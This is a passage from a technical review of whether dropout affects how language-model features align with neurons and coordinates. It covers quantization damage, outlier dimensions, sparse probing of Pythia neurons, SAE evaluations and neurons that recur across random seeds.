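| Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.001, no clipping | −0.09% | −1.36% |
| Clipping or no clipping, weight decay 0.001 | +0.41% | −1.36% |

Each of the other settings made a bigger difference than the most extreme change in dropout. Later work also suggests that weight decay matters. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed it from their 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the peak size of a massive activation is roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. If this held over the range that Ahmadian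 and colleagues tested, reducing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001 would make the peak ten times as large.

Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a model with 52 billion parameters using the settings that had worked best: bf16, gradient clipping, a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout. Its average accuracy was 77.31% before rounding and 77.39% afterwards. Elsewhere the paper gives losses of 0.24% and 0.26%, which would also be negligible. A large model trained without dropout can therefore be rounded with almost no loss of accuracy, but this result doesn't establish that the absence of dropout was responsible. The smaller runs suggest that a dropout rate of 0.1 might have worked just as well.

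### Why OPT and BLOOM can't isolate dropout

A comparison of released models seems to be much stronger evidence against dropout. On three benchmarks, 8-bit rounding reduced the average accuracy of the 52-billion-parameter model, which was trained without dropout, by 0.01%. The reported drop was about 42% for OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, which was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1.

But OPT was also trained in fp16 and the 52-billion-parameter model in bf16. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, was trained in bf16 too, and it is easier to round to 8 bits than OPT-175B is. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that OPT and BLOOM also differ in architecture, training data and infrastructure. One odd difference is that all of LayerNorm's learned scales in OPT-6B are exactly 1, as if somebody had fixed them. Ahmadian and colleagues found no mention of this in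 OPT's paper or code.

In the controlled runs, changing only the number format caused measurable damage, while raising dropout from 0 to OPT's rate of 0.1 caused none. Number format is therefore a more likely cause of OPT's fragility than dropout. But the damage was only about 1.1 percentage points with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.5 with a weight decay of 0.01, far below OPT's 42%. OPT's fragility probably has several causes, or one that the experiments didn't include. Length of training may contribute, because damage from rounding increased as training went on.

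BLOOM isn't robust to every kind of rounding either. When researchers rounded only the weights, to 4 bits, BLOOM-176B lost 29.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the 52-billion-parameter model lost 8.6%. Both were trained in bf16, so some other difference between them must also matter.

### From rounding damage to basis alignment

A clear effect of dropout on rounding would not establish an effect on basis alignment, though the two are related. For instance, randomly rotating the earlier example vector with one value of 60 would reduce its largest value to about 5, which would shrink the steps in 8-bit rounding from 0.47 to about 0.04.

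The size of the damage also depends on where the outlier occurs. Ahmadian and colleagues used a method that gives each token's vector its own scale:

$$XW \approx s_x \odot (X_Q W_Q) \odot s_w$$

Here $X_Q$ and $W_Q$ are the rounded activations and weights, $s_x$ contains one scale for each token, and $s_w$ contains one for each column of the weight matrix. With this method, a massive activation at the first token makes the rounding coarser only for that token. A model could therefore have extreme basis alignment at one position and lose very little accuracy.

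Ahmadian and colleagues also looked for outlier dimensions directly. None of their 6-billion-parameter models had any by the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, which requires values above 6. When they lowered the threshold to 4.2, only the model trained in fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01 had any, and it had six. They then produced the counts in the first table with a relative threshold, which treats a value as large if it is more than four standard deviations above the mean for its token.

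None of these counts clearly tracked the damage from rounding. The model with a weight decay of 0.001 and no clipping had two outlier dimensions, as many as the undamaged model with no dropout. A fully trained model with 410 million parameters had 55, yet its average accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The counts matched the damage in the worst case, where the fp16 model lost 1.73% and had eight outlier dimensions.

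These counts of outlier dimensions are more informative about alignment than the rounding results, because they measure something tied to individual coordinates at each dropout rate. As the rate rose from 0 to 0.4, the number of outlier dimensions stayed at two and the share of token positions affected rose from 33% to 45%, although the variance argument predicted that dropout would discourage such dimensions. The model trained at 0.8 had only one, which fits the prediction. But it was also much worse at language tasks, and outliers tend to increase as models improve, so its poor performance may explain the drop.

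A difference of one outlier dimension could also be due to chance. McClendon and colleagues found that models trained from different random seeds had between one and three coordinates with massive activations. Counting the outliers also doesn't measure their size, and dropout may change their size rather than their number.

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, give a more general reason not to infer alignment from rounding damage. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with different optimisers, matched the models on how well they predicted text, then rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits. Across six optimisers at 760 million parameters, neither kurtosis nor the max-to-median ratio predicted how accurate the models were after rounding.

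| Optimiser | Accuracy after rounding, 760M | Accuracy after rounding, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| AdamW | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Scion | 53.7% | Not tested |
| PSGD | 52.1% | Not tested |
| Muon | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| SOAP | 46.2% | Not tested |

Models trained with Shampoo had the highest ratios of largest value to median but generally lost the least accuracy, while those trained with Muon had the lowest ratios and lost far more. Shampoo's large outliers are somewhat surprising because its steps don't favour the original axes.

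Vlassis and colleagues explain the mismatch by following the rounding error through the network. Let $h_\ell$ be the activations after step $\ell$ of the original model and $h_\ell^q$ those of the rounded one. They split the relative squared error into three parts:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^q - h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2} = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

The first part, $A_\ell$, comes from errors that earlier steps introduced, $B_\ell$ comes from rounding at the current step, and $C_\ell$ is the interaction between them. Outliers mainly affect $B_\ell$, but $A_\ell$ made up most of the total in nearly all cases. If each of 50 steps multiplied the existing squared error by 1.1, an error from the start would grow more than a hundredfold. The models trained with Muon amplified errors the most in their linear layers, which may be why they did so badly despite their small outliers.

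This experiment used 4 bits instead of 8 and did not vary dropout, so kurtosis might still predict rounding damage among models that differ only in dropout. Researchers would have to measure both to find out. They can't infer the answer from the small losses at high dropout rates in the earlier study.

### Effects on accuracy and editing

Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout still helps when a model sees its training data only once. They trained BERT, which predicts missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters at several dropout rates.

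Models trained without dropout predicted text better than models trained with it. They also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than a similar ungrammatical one; SQuAD, which tests whether it can answer questions about a passage; and MNLI, which tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. "Early dropout", which uses dropout only in the first part of training, was also worse than no dropout.

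Thomas (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, training two models about the size of GPT-2 small on 3.3 billion tokens and changing only the dropout rate. Test loss was 3.692 with a rate of 0.1 and 3.641 without dropout, so perplexity fell from about 40.1 to 38.1. With only one run at each rate, this would be weak evidence alone, but Ahmadian and colleagues also got their most accurate model without dropout.

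Liu and colleagues' editing experiments come closer to the question of how models store information. They tested two ways of changing what BERT had learned:

- MEND starts from the gradient for a corrected fact, and a small additional network converts that gradient into a change to the model's weights. It worked better on models trained without dropout.
- ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns to adjust the model's hidden vectors within a small subspace. It worked equally well with and without dropout.

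Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several copies of a fact, so changing one copy leaves the others in place. This would explain both results if ReFT acts at a point where the copies have already been combined. It also agrees with Marshall and Kirchner's theory that dropout encourages redundancy. But the explanation remains a hypothesis, because Liu and colleagues did not locate the copies. Models trained without dropout were also better in general, and their gradients may have been more useful to MEND. The editing results do not extend to Pythia, because Liu and colleagues edited only BERT.

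The editing methods don't distinguish between several copies of a fact that each occupy a single neuron and copies that are each spread over many. ReFT's subspace, for example, can point in any direction, so rotating the hidden vectors and the subspace together would produce the same edit. Its equal success with and without dropout therefore doesn't show whether dropout changes how features line up with the axes.

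### The missing test of matched models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured kurtosis by layer, the number of neurons a probe needs, or the interpretability of single neurons in language models that differ only in dropout. The closest work is by Bereska and colleagues, who varied dropout in small networks trained on a parity task. They also estimated the number of features in each layer of Pythia-70M, but had no version trained with dropout to compare it with.

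The pairs of Pythia models that Liu and colleagues trained would suit this test well. Two other candidates, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-alldropout* and *pythia-160m-attndropout*, are public. Judging by their names, the first was trained with dropout throughout and the second with dropout only on attention weights. Anyone can compare them with the standard Pythia-160M, which was trained without dropout.

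If the names are accurate, *pythia-160m-attndropout* would be a useful control. Dropout on attention weights changes which tokens the model draws on, but it doesn't remove individual residual coordinates or MLP neurons. A change in alignment that appeared only in the other model would therefore suggest that dropout on the hidden layers caused it. But EleutherAI provides no model card for either model, so a researcher would need to confirm the dropout rates and check that data, training length and other settings match before relying on the comparison.

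The test itself would be inexpensive, because it requires no training of language models:

1. Run the same texts through each model and record the residual stream and the MLP neurons at every layer.
2. Calculate the kurtosis of the residual stream separately for each layer and token position, as Kaul and colleagues do, so that massive activations at the first token don't hide changes elsewhere. Repeat the calculation without the few largest coordinates.
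3. Train probes that may use only $k$ neurons to predict properties of the text, such as its language. Do this for several values of $k$, starting at 1.
4. Apply the random-rotation control to every measurement.

For the probes, the quantity to compare is how much accuracy depends on using the original neurons:

$$\Delta_k = \text{accuracy with } k \text{ neurons} - \text{accuracy with } k \text{ rotated axes}$$

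If dropout aligns features with neurons, $\Delta_k$ should be larger in the model trained with dropout, especially when $k$ is small. Comparing raw accuracy would be misleading because one model may represent a property more clearly in every basis. The toy models predict that a dropout rate of 0.1 will change alignment little, or perhaps reduce it slightly.

Differences in quality could distort the result, since models trained without dropout predict text better and better models tend to have more outliers. Researchers could partly address this with Pythia's public checkpoints, by comparing the dropout model with both the finished standard model and an earlier checkpoint whose loss matches the dropout model's. If the difference in kurtosis disappeared in the second comparison, dropout would probably have affected outliers only by slowing learning.

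Random variation between training runs is harder to deal with. McClendon and colleagues examined three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds and found no overlap between their three largest coordinates. Researchers therefore have to compare the overall strength of alignment instead of matching coordinates by number. EleutherAI also publishes versions of Pythia-160M trained from other seeds, such as *pythia-160m-seed1*. Comparing these would show how much alignment varies when dropout stays the same.

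There is only one public model for each kind of dropout. Even if dropout had no effect, a model trained with it would have the highest or lowest score about 18% of the time in a comparison with ten models trained without it. The public models could reveal a large effect, but detecting a small one would require several new training runs with dropout.

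## Sparse probing of single neurons in Pythia

Pythia is the best-studied model for testing whether MLP neurons align with features without dropout, though measuring how much dropout adds to alignment would take two matched models, one trained with dropout and one without. Some of Pythia's neurons track a recognisable property of the text, such as whether it is in French, and affect the model's predictions. In one controlled test, its neurons also identified phrases better than random directions in the same layers did, but its residual coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions.

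*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provides most of this evidence and predates the study of GPT-2's universal neurons. It tested for more than 100 features in the first release of seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting and the occupations of people named in the text.

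### How a k-sparse probe works

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons. Gurnee and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

1. Label the text. Each token gets a yes-or-no label, such as whether it is a verb. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, the passage gets the label.
2. Run the model and record every MLP neuron in one layer, after the nonlinearity. For a labelled passage, average each neuron's activity over the tokens.
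3. Choose $k$ neurons. The simplest method takes those whose average activity differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from those $k$ neurons alone.
5. Test the classifier on text that it has not seen.

The third step is the hard one, because a layer with thousands of neurons has an enormous number of possible subsets. For small $k$, they also spent up to one minute running an algorithm that searches for the provably best subset. For larger $k$, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped the ones with the smallest weights.

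The score in the last step is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 tokens are verbs, and a neuron is active on 180 of them and on 60 other tokens. As a verb detector, the neuron has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82. F1 also depends on how common the feature is. A probe that labels every token a verb scores 0.33 here, but it would score 0.67 if half the tokens were verbs.

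The table gives average F1 across models and features, using the best layer for each feature.

| Neurons in the probe | Random neurons | Largest difference in averages | Search for the best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron did better than eight random ones, and the simple selection method was nearly as good as the elaborate search. These results don't establish basis alignment, because the comparison doesn't use a randomly rotated basis as a control.

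In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues reduced $k$ from 256 to 1 and measured how much F1 fell. If it hardly falls, one neuron carries nearly all the information that a linear probe can get from 256. If it falls a lot, the probe needs several neurons. The feature may be in superposition, it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron, or it may be a single direction that isn't near any axis.

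### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues expected that properties of whole passages would be likely to have their own neurons. For example, the language of a text affects the prediction of almost every word, so confusing it with something else would worsen many predictions. They found neurons for several languages in Pythia-70M, for programming languages in Pythia-1B, and for sources of text, such as patents, in Pythia-6.9B.

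The probe for French used each neuron's average activation over a passage, so it could have picked out a neuron that responds only to French nouns. To rule this out, the researchers recorded the neuron's activation on every token and found that it was active on French text generally. One neuron in layer 6 of Pythia-1B is similarly specific to the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but this neuron responds to it only in Go code.

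Setting the French neuron in Pythia-70M to zero on every token raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and left other languages almost unaffected. This is a large effect for one of 12,288 neurons, and it shows that the model uses the information about French that the neuron contains. In Pythia-6.9B, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so others may well perform part of the same function.

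The French neuron also responds to French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. These exceptions make sense, but they make it difficult to say exactly which feature a neuron represents. Gurnee and colleagues consider the neurons monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature, but say that this is extremely hard to prove. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that a sample of text would miss it.

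### Three neurons for "social security"

Early layers look quite different. Pythia's tokenizer splits "social security" into two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. A model has to recognise far more such phrases than it has neurons. For each of 21 phrases, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 short passages that ended with the phrase and 8,000 in which only one of the last two words matched the phrase's word in that position.

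Many single neurons separated these examples almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so they were polysemantic and had looked specific only because the test was narrow.

Three neurons in one layer identify the phrase "social security" much better together than individually. Each is active on the phrase and mostly inactive on word pairs containing only one of the two words, but each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activity separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

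The sum of three neurons' activations can identify a phrase that no single neuron identifies reliably. Suppose, hypothetically, that "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 2, but each neuron also reaches 3 on some unrelated phrase. If each unrelated phrase activates only one of the three neurons, the sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for any unrelated phrase.

Phrases are suited to sharing neurons because they exclude one another. Shared neurons cause the most confusion when the model has to represent two phrases at once, and it never has to do this for "social security" and "prime factors" because the current token can't complete both.

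Gurnee and colleagues support this account with a small construction. They place $n$ mutually exclusive features at equal angles on a circle of radius $\alpha$, then recover them with a ReLU and a bias $b$. Recovery is exact if

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

As the number of features rises from 5 to 100, $\alpha$ grows from about 1.2 to about 22.5 and $b$ falls from about −0.45 to about −506. Packing more features into the same space therefore takes larger weights and a much more negative bias. In all seven Pythia models, neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers had unusually large weights and unusually negative biases. This is only suggestive, because the construction describes storage in a small vector such as the residual stream, not computation by MLP neurons, and something else could produce the same pattern.

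Three neurons are enough to detect the feature "social security", though it isn't aligned with any single one. A random direction, by contrast, would have some weight on every neuron in the layer, so the neuron axes can matter even where no neuron has a single meaning.

### Neurons compared with random directions

Gurnee and colleagues tested for neuron-basis alignment in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B, which have 8,192 neurons each. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which replaced each neuron with a random mixture of all of them. In both the original and the mixed activations, they took the 100 axes with the largest difference in averages, fitted a one-axis probe to each and kept the 50 best. They repeated this with five random matrices.

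Single neurons identified the compound words better than random mixtures of neurons did. The best mixtures were chosen by the same search as the best neurons, so picking the best of many candidates can't explain the result. Probes with several neurons also generally had a lower loss than probes with the same number of random axes. As the number of neurons, $k$, grew, the loss fell steadily up to a point, after which more neurons didn't help. That point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase.

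Typically, between one and five neurons were clearly more accurate than the rest, with a long tail of others that were still fairly accurate. The true gap between neurons and random directions may be larger than the test measured, because the test only required distinguishing a phrase from others that share one of its words, and clues from the surrounding text could have helped the random directions.

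This is the best evidence that Pythia's features align with its MLP neurons more than expected by chance. But it covers only one kind of feature in four early layers of one model, and French is not among the features. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the best $k$ neurons with $k$ random directions for all their groups of features, but this baseline is weaker because they don't search for the best random directions.

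### Effects of model size

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. The decrease was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones. For some of the simplest features, such as capital letters, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing processes. A larger model can give rarer features their own neurons, which makes those features easier to find with $k = 1$. But it can also split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphatic online posts. No single neuron would then match the label "all capitals", and F1 at $k = 1$ would fall even though each new neuron had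 a clearer meaning.

A falling score is therefore ambiguous evidence about alignment, and comparing models of different sizes with the same labels can give the wrong impression.

### How a good probe can mislead

Probes find correlations, so a neuron that predicts the researcher's label may be responding to a different property. One Pythia neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. Several neurons that seemed to identify athletes in particular sports responded to almost any word about the sport, and the one for ice hockey players appeared to respond to Canada.

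The data can contain shortcuts too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes an SAE feature that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. The feature was mainly active on punctuation, and in that dataset the ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

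Reading the texts that activate a neuron most is a common check, but it can make the neuron seem more specialized than it is. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responds to "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words starting with "Schönhe", so somebody who looked only at those 20 would conclude that it had one very narrow meaning.

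When a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, composition can look like superposition. A model could represent "athlete" with a separate neuron for each sport, or "living female footballer" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. A probe for either feature would do badly with one neuron and well with several, even though each neuron had a single meaning. For the athlete, a researcher can check which neurons are active together, since each person should activate only one. That check doesn't help with the footballer, because all three neurons should be active at once, as they would be in superposition.

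Even a neuron that passes every check is evidence of alignment only for its own feature, so these results can't be used to estimate how many of Pythia's features lie along neurons. The study tested about 100 features that people can name and label, and some of them had no single neuron that detected them well. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to distinguish true from false statements with 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it was detecting unexpected words rather than falsehood. Some neurons tracked people's gender or occupation, but removing one had very little effect on the model's answers about those attributes.

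### A German neuron during training

Researchers can use Pythia's saved checkpoints to see whether a neuron's accuracy and its usefulness develop together. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, which responds to German. They fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 activations from German and English text and tested it on another 4,000. To measure the neuron's effect, they fixed it at its average value on English text, which removes the German signal but keeps any constant that later layers rely on.

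The neuron separated the two languages with an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30, but the model made little use of it at first. Ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100.

Quirke and colleagues found that 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training. Most of them lost this accuracy soon after checkpoint 10, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron. It may also be weak evidence of alignment for a feature as easy to detect as language. If German and English text produce very different activity throughout a layer, many random directions could also separate them, and only a random-rotation control would show how many.

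The ablation results for neuron 669 are harder to dismiss. Quirke and colleagues measured the neuron's direct and indirect effects separately. For the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but held all later layers at their original values, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the output changed. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but gave the later layers the values they had taken when it was ablated.

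The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. Its direct effect makes common German tokens more likely and barely changes the likelihood of common English ones. Its indirect effect comes through later MLP layers that complete common German sequences of three tokens. Ablating the neuron in the final model more than doubled the loss on a set of such sequences, but the researchers chose sequences that depended strongly on the neuron, so the increase isn't typical of German text.

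The model could predict these sequences by about checkpoint 10, long before its predictions depended on the German neuron, and they improved very little as that dependence grew. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the neuron reduces interference by preventing the later layers from reacting to similar sequences in other languages. They also note that the sequence detectors are not aligned with single neurons. One mechanism can evidently combine a feature that lies along a neuron with others that don't.

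*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a related trend for grammatical agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts the neurons that pass a threshold based on their causal effect at the subject of the sentence. In Pythia-1B, the count changed as follows:

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
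| Neurons | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

Of the final 31 neurons, 29 were already in the set at step 50,000, so the set had mostly stabilized by then. At a stricter threshold, the count rose again at the end of training, probably because the finished model also uses neurons at the position where it predicts the verb. Overall, the count still tended to fall during training, with no dropout to encourage or discourage the decline.

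### Interpretability scores for coordinates, neurons and SAE features

Probes start from a label the researcher has chosen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) instead started with an axis and asked a language model to describe it. They mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

GPT-4 read five passages on which an axis was highly active and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the axis's activity on ten other passages, five with high activity and five random. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. SAE features had the highest average scores, but the scores of the first five in one layer of the residual stream ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for the number 5.

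Cunningham and colleagues scored residual coordinates, random directions and SAE features in the same way, and also analysed MLP layers.

| Part of the model | Original axes | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | No more interpretable than random directions | Far more interpretable in early layers; little advantage in the last layer |
| MLP | Less interpretable than many SAE features | Many better than neurons, but many others never active |

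The result for the residual stream is a direct test of alignment, and it is negative. This is consistent with Pythia having outlier dimensions, because a dimension can have extreme values without being interpretable. The outliers made it harder for Cunningham and colleagues to find the residual coordinate that best represented an apostrophe. Three of the four coordinates with the most extreme values were outlier dimensions, and the fourth was highly active on apostrophes but represented other things at lower values.

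The paper also found that kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, correlated only weakly with interpretability across the directions it studied. It gives two values for this correlation, 0.15 and 0.24.

The advantage of SAE features over neurons in the MLP result is compatible with neurons being much better units than random directions, as the compound-word test suggests they are. The SAE also could not simply replace the neurons with a larger set of clearer features, because in an SAE with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the features might be active often enough to score.

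### Later comparisons with SAE features

Researchers now use k-sparse probing mostly to evaluate SAEs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Their probing test has 35 yes-or-no tasks on subjects including languages, professions and news topics. On layer 12 of Gemma, probes on every SAE's latents did significantly better than probes on the same number of raw residual coordinates, which scored 0.65.

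*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.722 over five runs of the test, using one feature from a standard SAE for the same layer. Two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of about 0.07 between the SAE feature and the raw coordinates is twice that, although it compares results from separate studies. The test is much less useful for comparing similar SAEs, because which one scored higher depended on the random seed used in training.

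These comparisons show that SAE features match human labels better than residual coordinates do. They are weaker evidence on whether the coordinates are special, because an SAE with 65,000 features also provides many more candidates. Probing an equal number of random directions would test whether the number of candidates explains the better match.

Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs a harder test, comparing them with full linear probes on 113 datasets. On Gemma-2-9B, adding SAE probes to a researcher's other methods did not consistently improve results, even with little data or wrong labels. The main results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B. SAE features could also be narrower than they looked. One identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French.

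The success of the study's standard full probe can't show whether the original axes are special. The probe uses every coordinate and penalises the sum of its squared weights, so rotating the activations changes neither the best fit nor the penalty.

All three studies probed the residual stream, so they don't change the evidence on Pythia's MLP neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Chaudhary and Geiger found SAE features worse than neurons at separating facts about geography, but that study used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI trained with dropout.

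## Neurons that recur across random seeds in GPT-2 and Pythia

Sparse probing can only test features that a researcher has thought to label. Researchers can also look for meaningful neurons without labels, by training the same model several times from different random seeds and finding neurons that are active on the same text each time. Gurnee and colleagues call these universal neurons. By their measure, about 1.3% of the neurons in Pythia-160M are universal. This model was trained without dropout, so neurons can recur across seeds without it. Of the two GPT-2 models they tested, both trained with dropout, one had a similar share of universal neurons and the other had a larger share.

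### Why recurrence is evidence of alignment

A random seed determines a model's initial weights and often the order of its training data. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, two models trained from different seeds would represent the same feature along unrelated directions. A neuron in one model might still correlate with some neurons in the other, but no better than with random mixtures of them. If it correlates much better with a single neuron than with random mixtures, both models represent the same feature along a neuron axis.

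Gurnee and colleagues measured this on 100 million tokens, using their version of the random-rotation control. For a neuron $i$ in a reference model, let $r_i(m)$ be its highest correlation with any single neuron in another model $m$. Let $b_i(m)$, the baseline, be its highest correlation with any random mixture of the neurons in one of that model's layers. The excess correlation $e_i$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the set $M$ of other models:

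$$e_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\bigl[r_i(m) - b_i(m)\bigr]$$

A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

Suppose model $m$ contains an exact copy of neuron $i$, in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Then $r_i(m)$ is 1. A random mixture typically correlates with the copied neuron at about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the best of 4,096 mixtures reaches about 0.06. The excess is therefore about 0.94. In a real layer, neurons correlate with one another, so the mixtures correlate more strongly with the copied neuron.

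Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. A cut-off of 0.5 excludes some neurons that do recur, because the excess can't be larger than 1 minus the baseline. If random mixtures already reach 0.55, a neuron fails even if the other model contains a perfect copy. This might happen with a feature that affects a whole layer, such as the language of a text. A polysemantic neuron can also fail because each model may combine different features in one neuron. The share of universal neurons is therefore not an estimate of how many features are aligned.

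### How many neurons recur

The GPT-2 models in this study are replications that Stanford trained from five seeds at each of two sizes, with dropout on the MLP output but not on the neurons.

| Model | Dropout rate | Layers | MLP neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.1 | 24 | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT2-small | 0.1 | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% |

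In GPT2-medium, universal neurons matched fairly consistently across models. The difference between a neuron's best match in the most similar model and in the least similar one averaged 0.105. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M have nearly equal shares of universal neurons and almost identical distributions of excess correlation, which suggests that dropout makes little difference, although GPT2-medium has more than two and a half times as many neurons. GPT2-small has the same number of layers, attention heads, residual coordinates and neurons as Pythia-160M, but more than three times as many universal neurons, which would suggest that dropout increases recurrence.

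Neither comparison isolates dropout. Stanford trained its GPT-2 models in 32-bit precision on web pages, while EleutherAI trained Pythia in 16-bit precision on the Pile, a more varied collection of text. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, which may make it easier for neurons to track absolute position, whereas Pythia encodes position inside its attention layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, which could explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models but not the one between GPT2-small and Pythia-160M.

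They interpret the low shares as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. This is reasonable, since nearly 99% of Pythia's neurons fail the test. But about 460 neurons in Pythia-160M match single neurons in other training runs far better than they match random mixtures. Because Pythia was trained without dropout, these neurons show that alignment doesn't require it.

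### What the recurring neurons respond to

In all three models, universal neurons tend to have large weights and a strongly negative bias. Weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful. They are inactive on most tokens and very active on a few, as a neuron that detects one fairly rare feature would be. The values of other neurons before the nonlinearity usually look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3.

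Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of these neurons by hand, then used automatic tests to sort them into families.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous token | A particular kind of token just before the current one | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Certain positions in the text, whatever the words | First three layers |
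| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Context | A topic or type of text, such as medical abstracts | Not stated |

Some unigram neurons respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

The examples in these families come from GPT-2, so they don't show that Pythia's universal neurons belong to the same families. Sparse probing has found context neurons in Pythia, though. For five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for every token. Some neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower them. In GPT2-medium, neurons that raise scores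 become more common after the halfway point, but neurons that lower them are more common at the very end. The pattern in Pythia was largely the same, so it doesn't depend on dropout.

The test for position neurons comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero, which made it possible to measure how much information a token's position gives about whether a neuron is active. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten position neurons together covered every position in the text.

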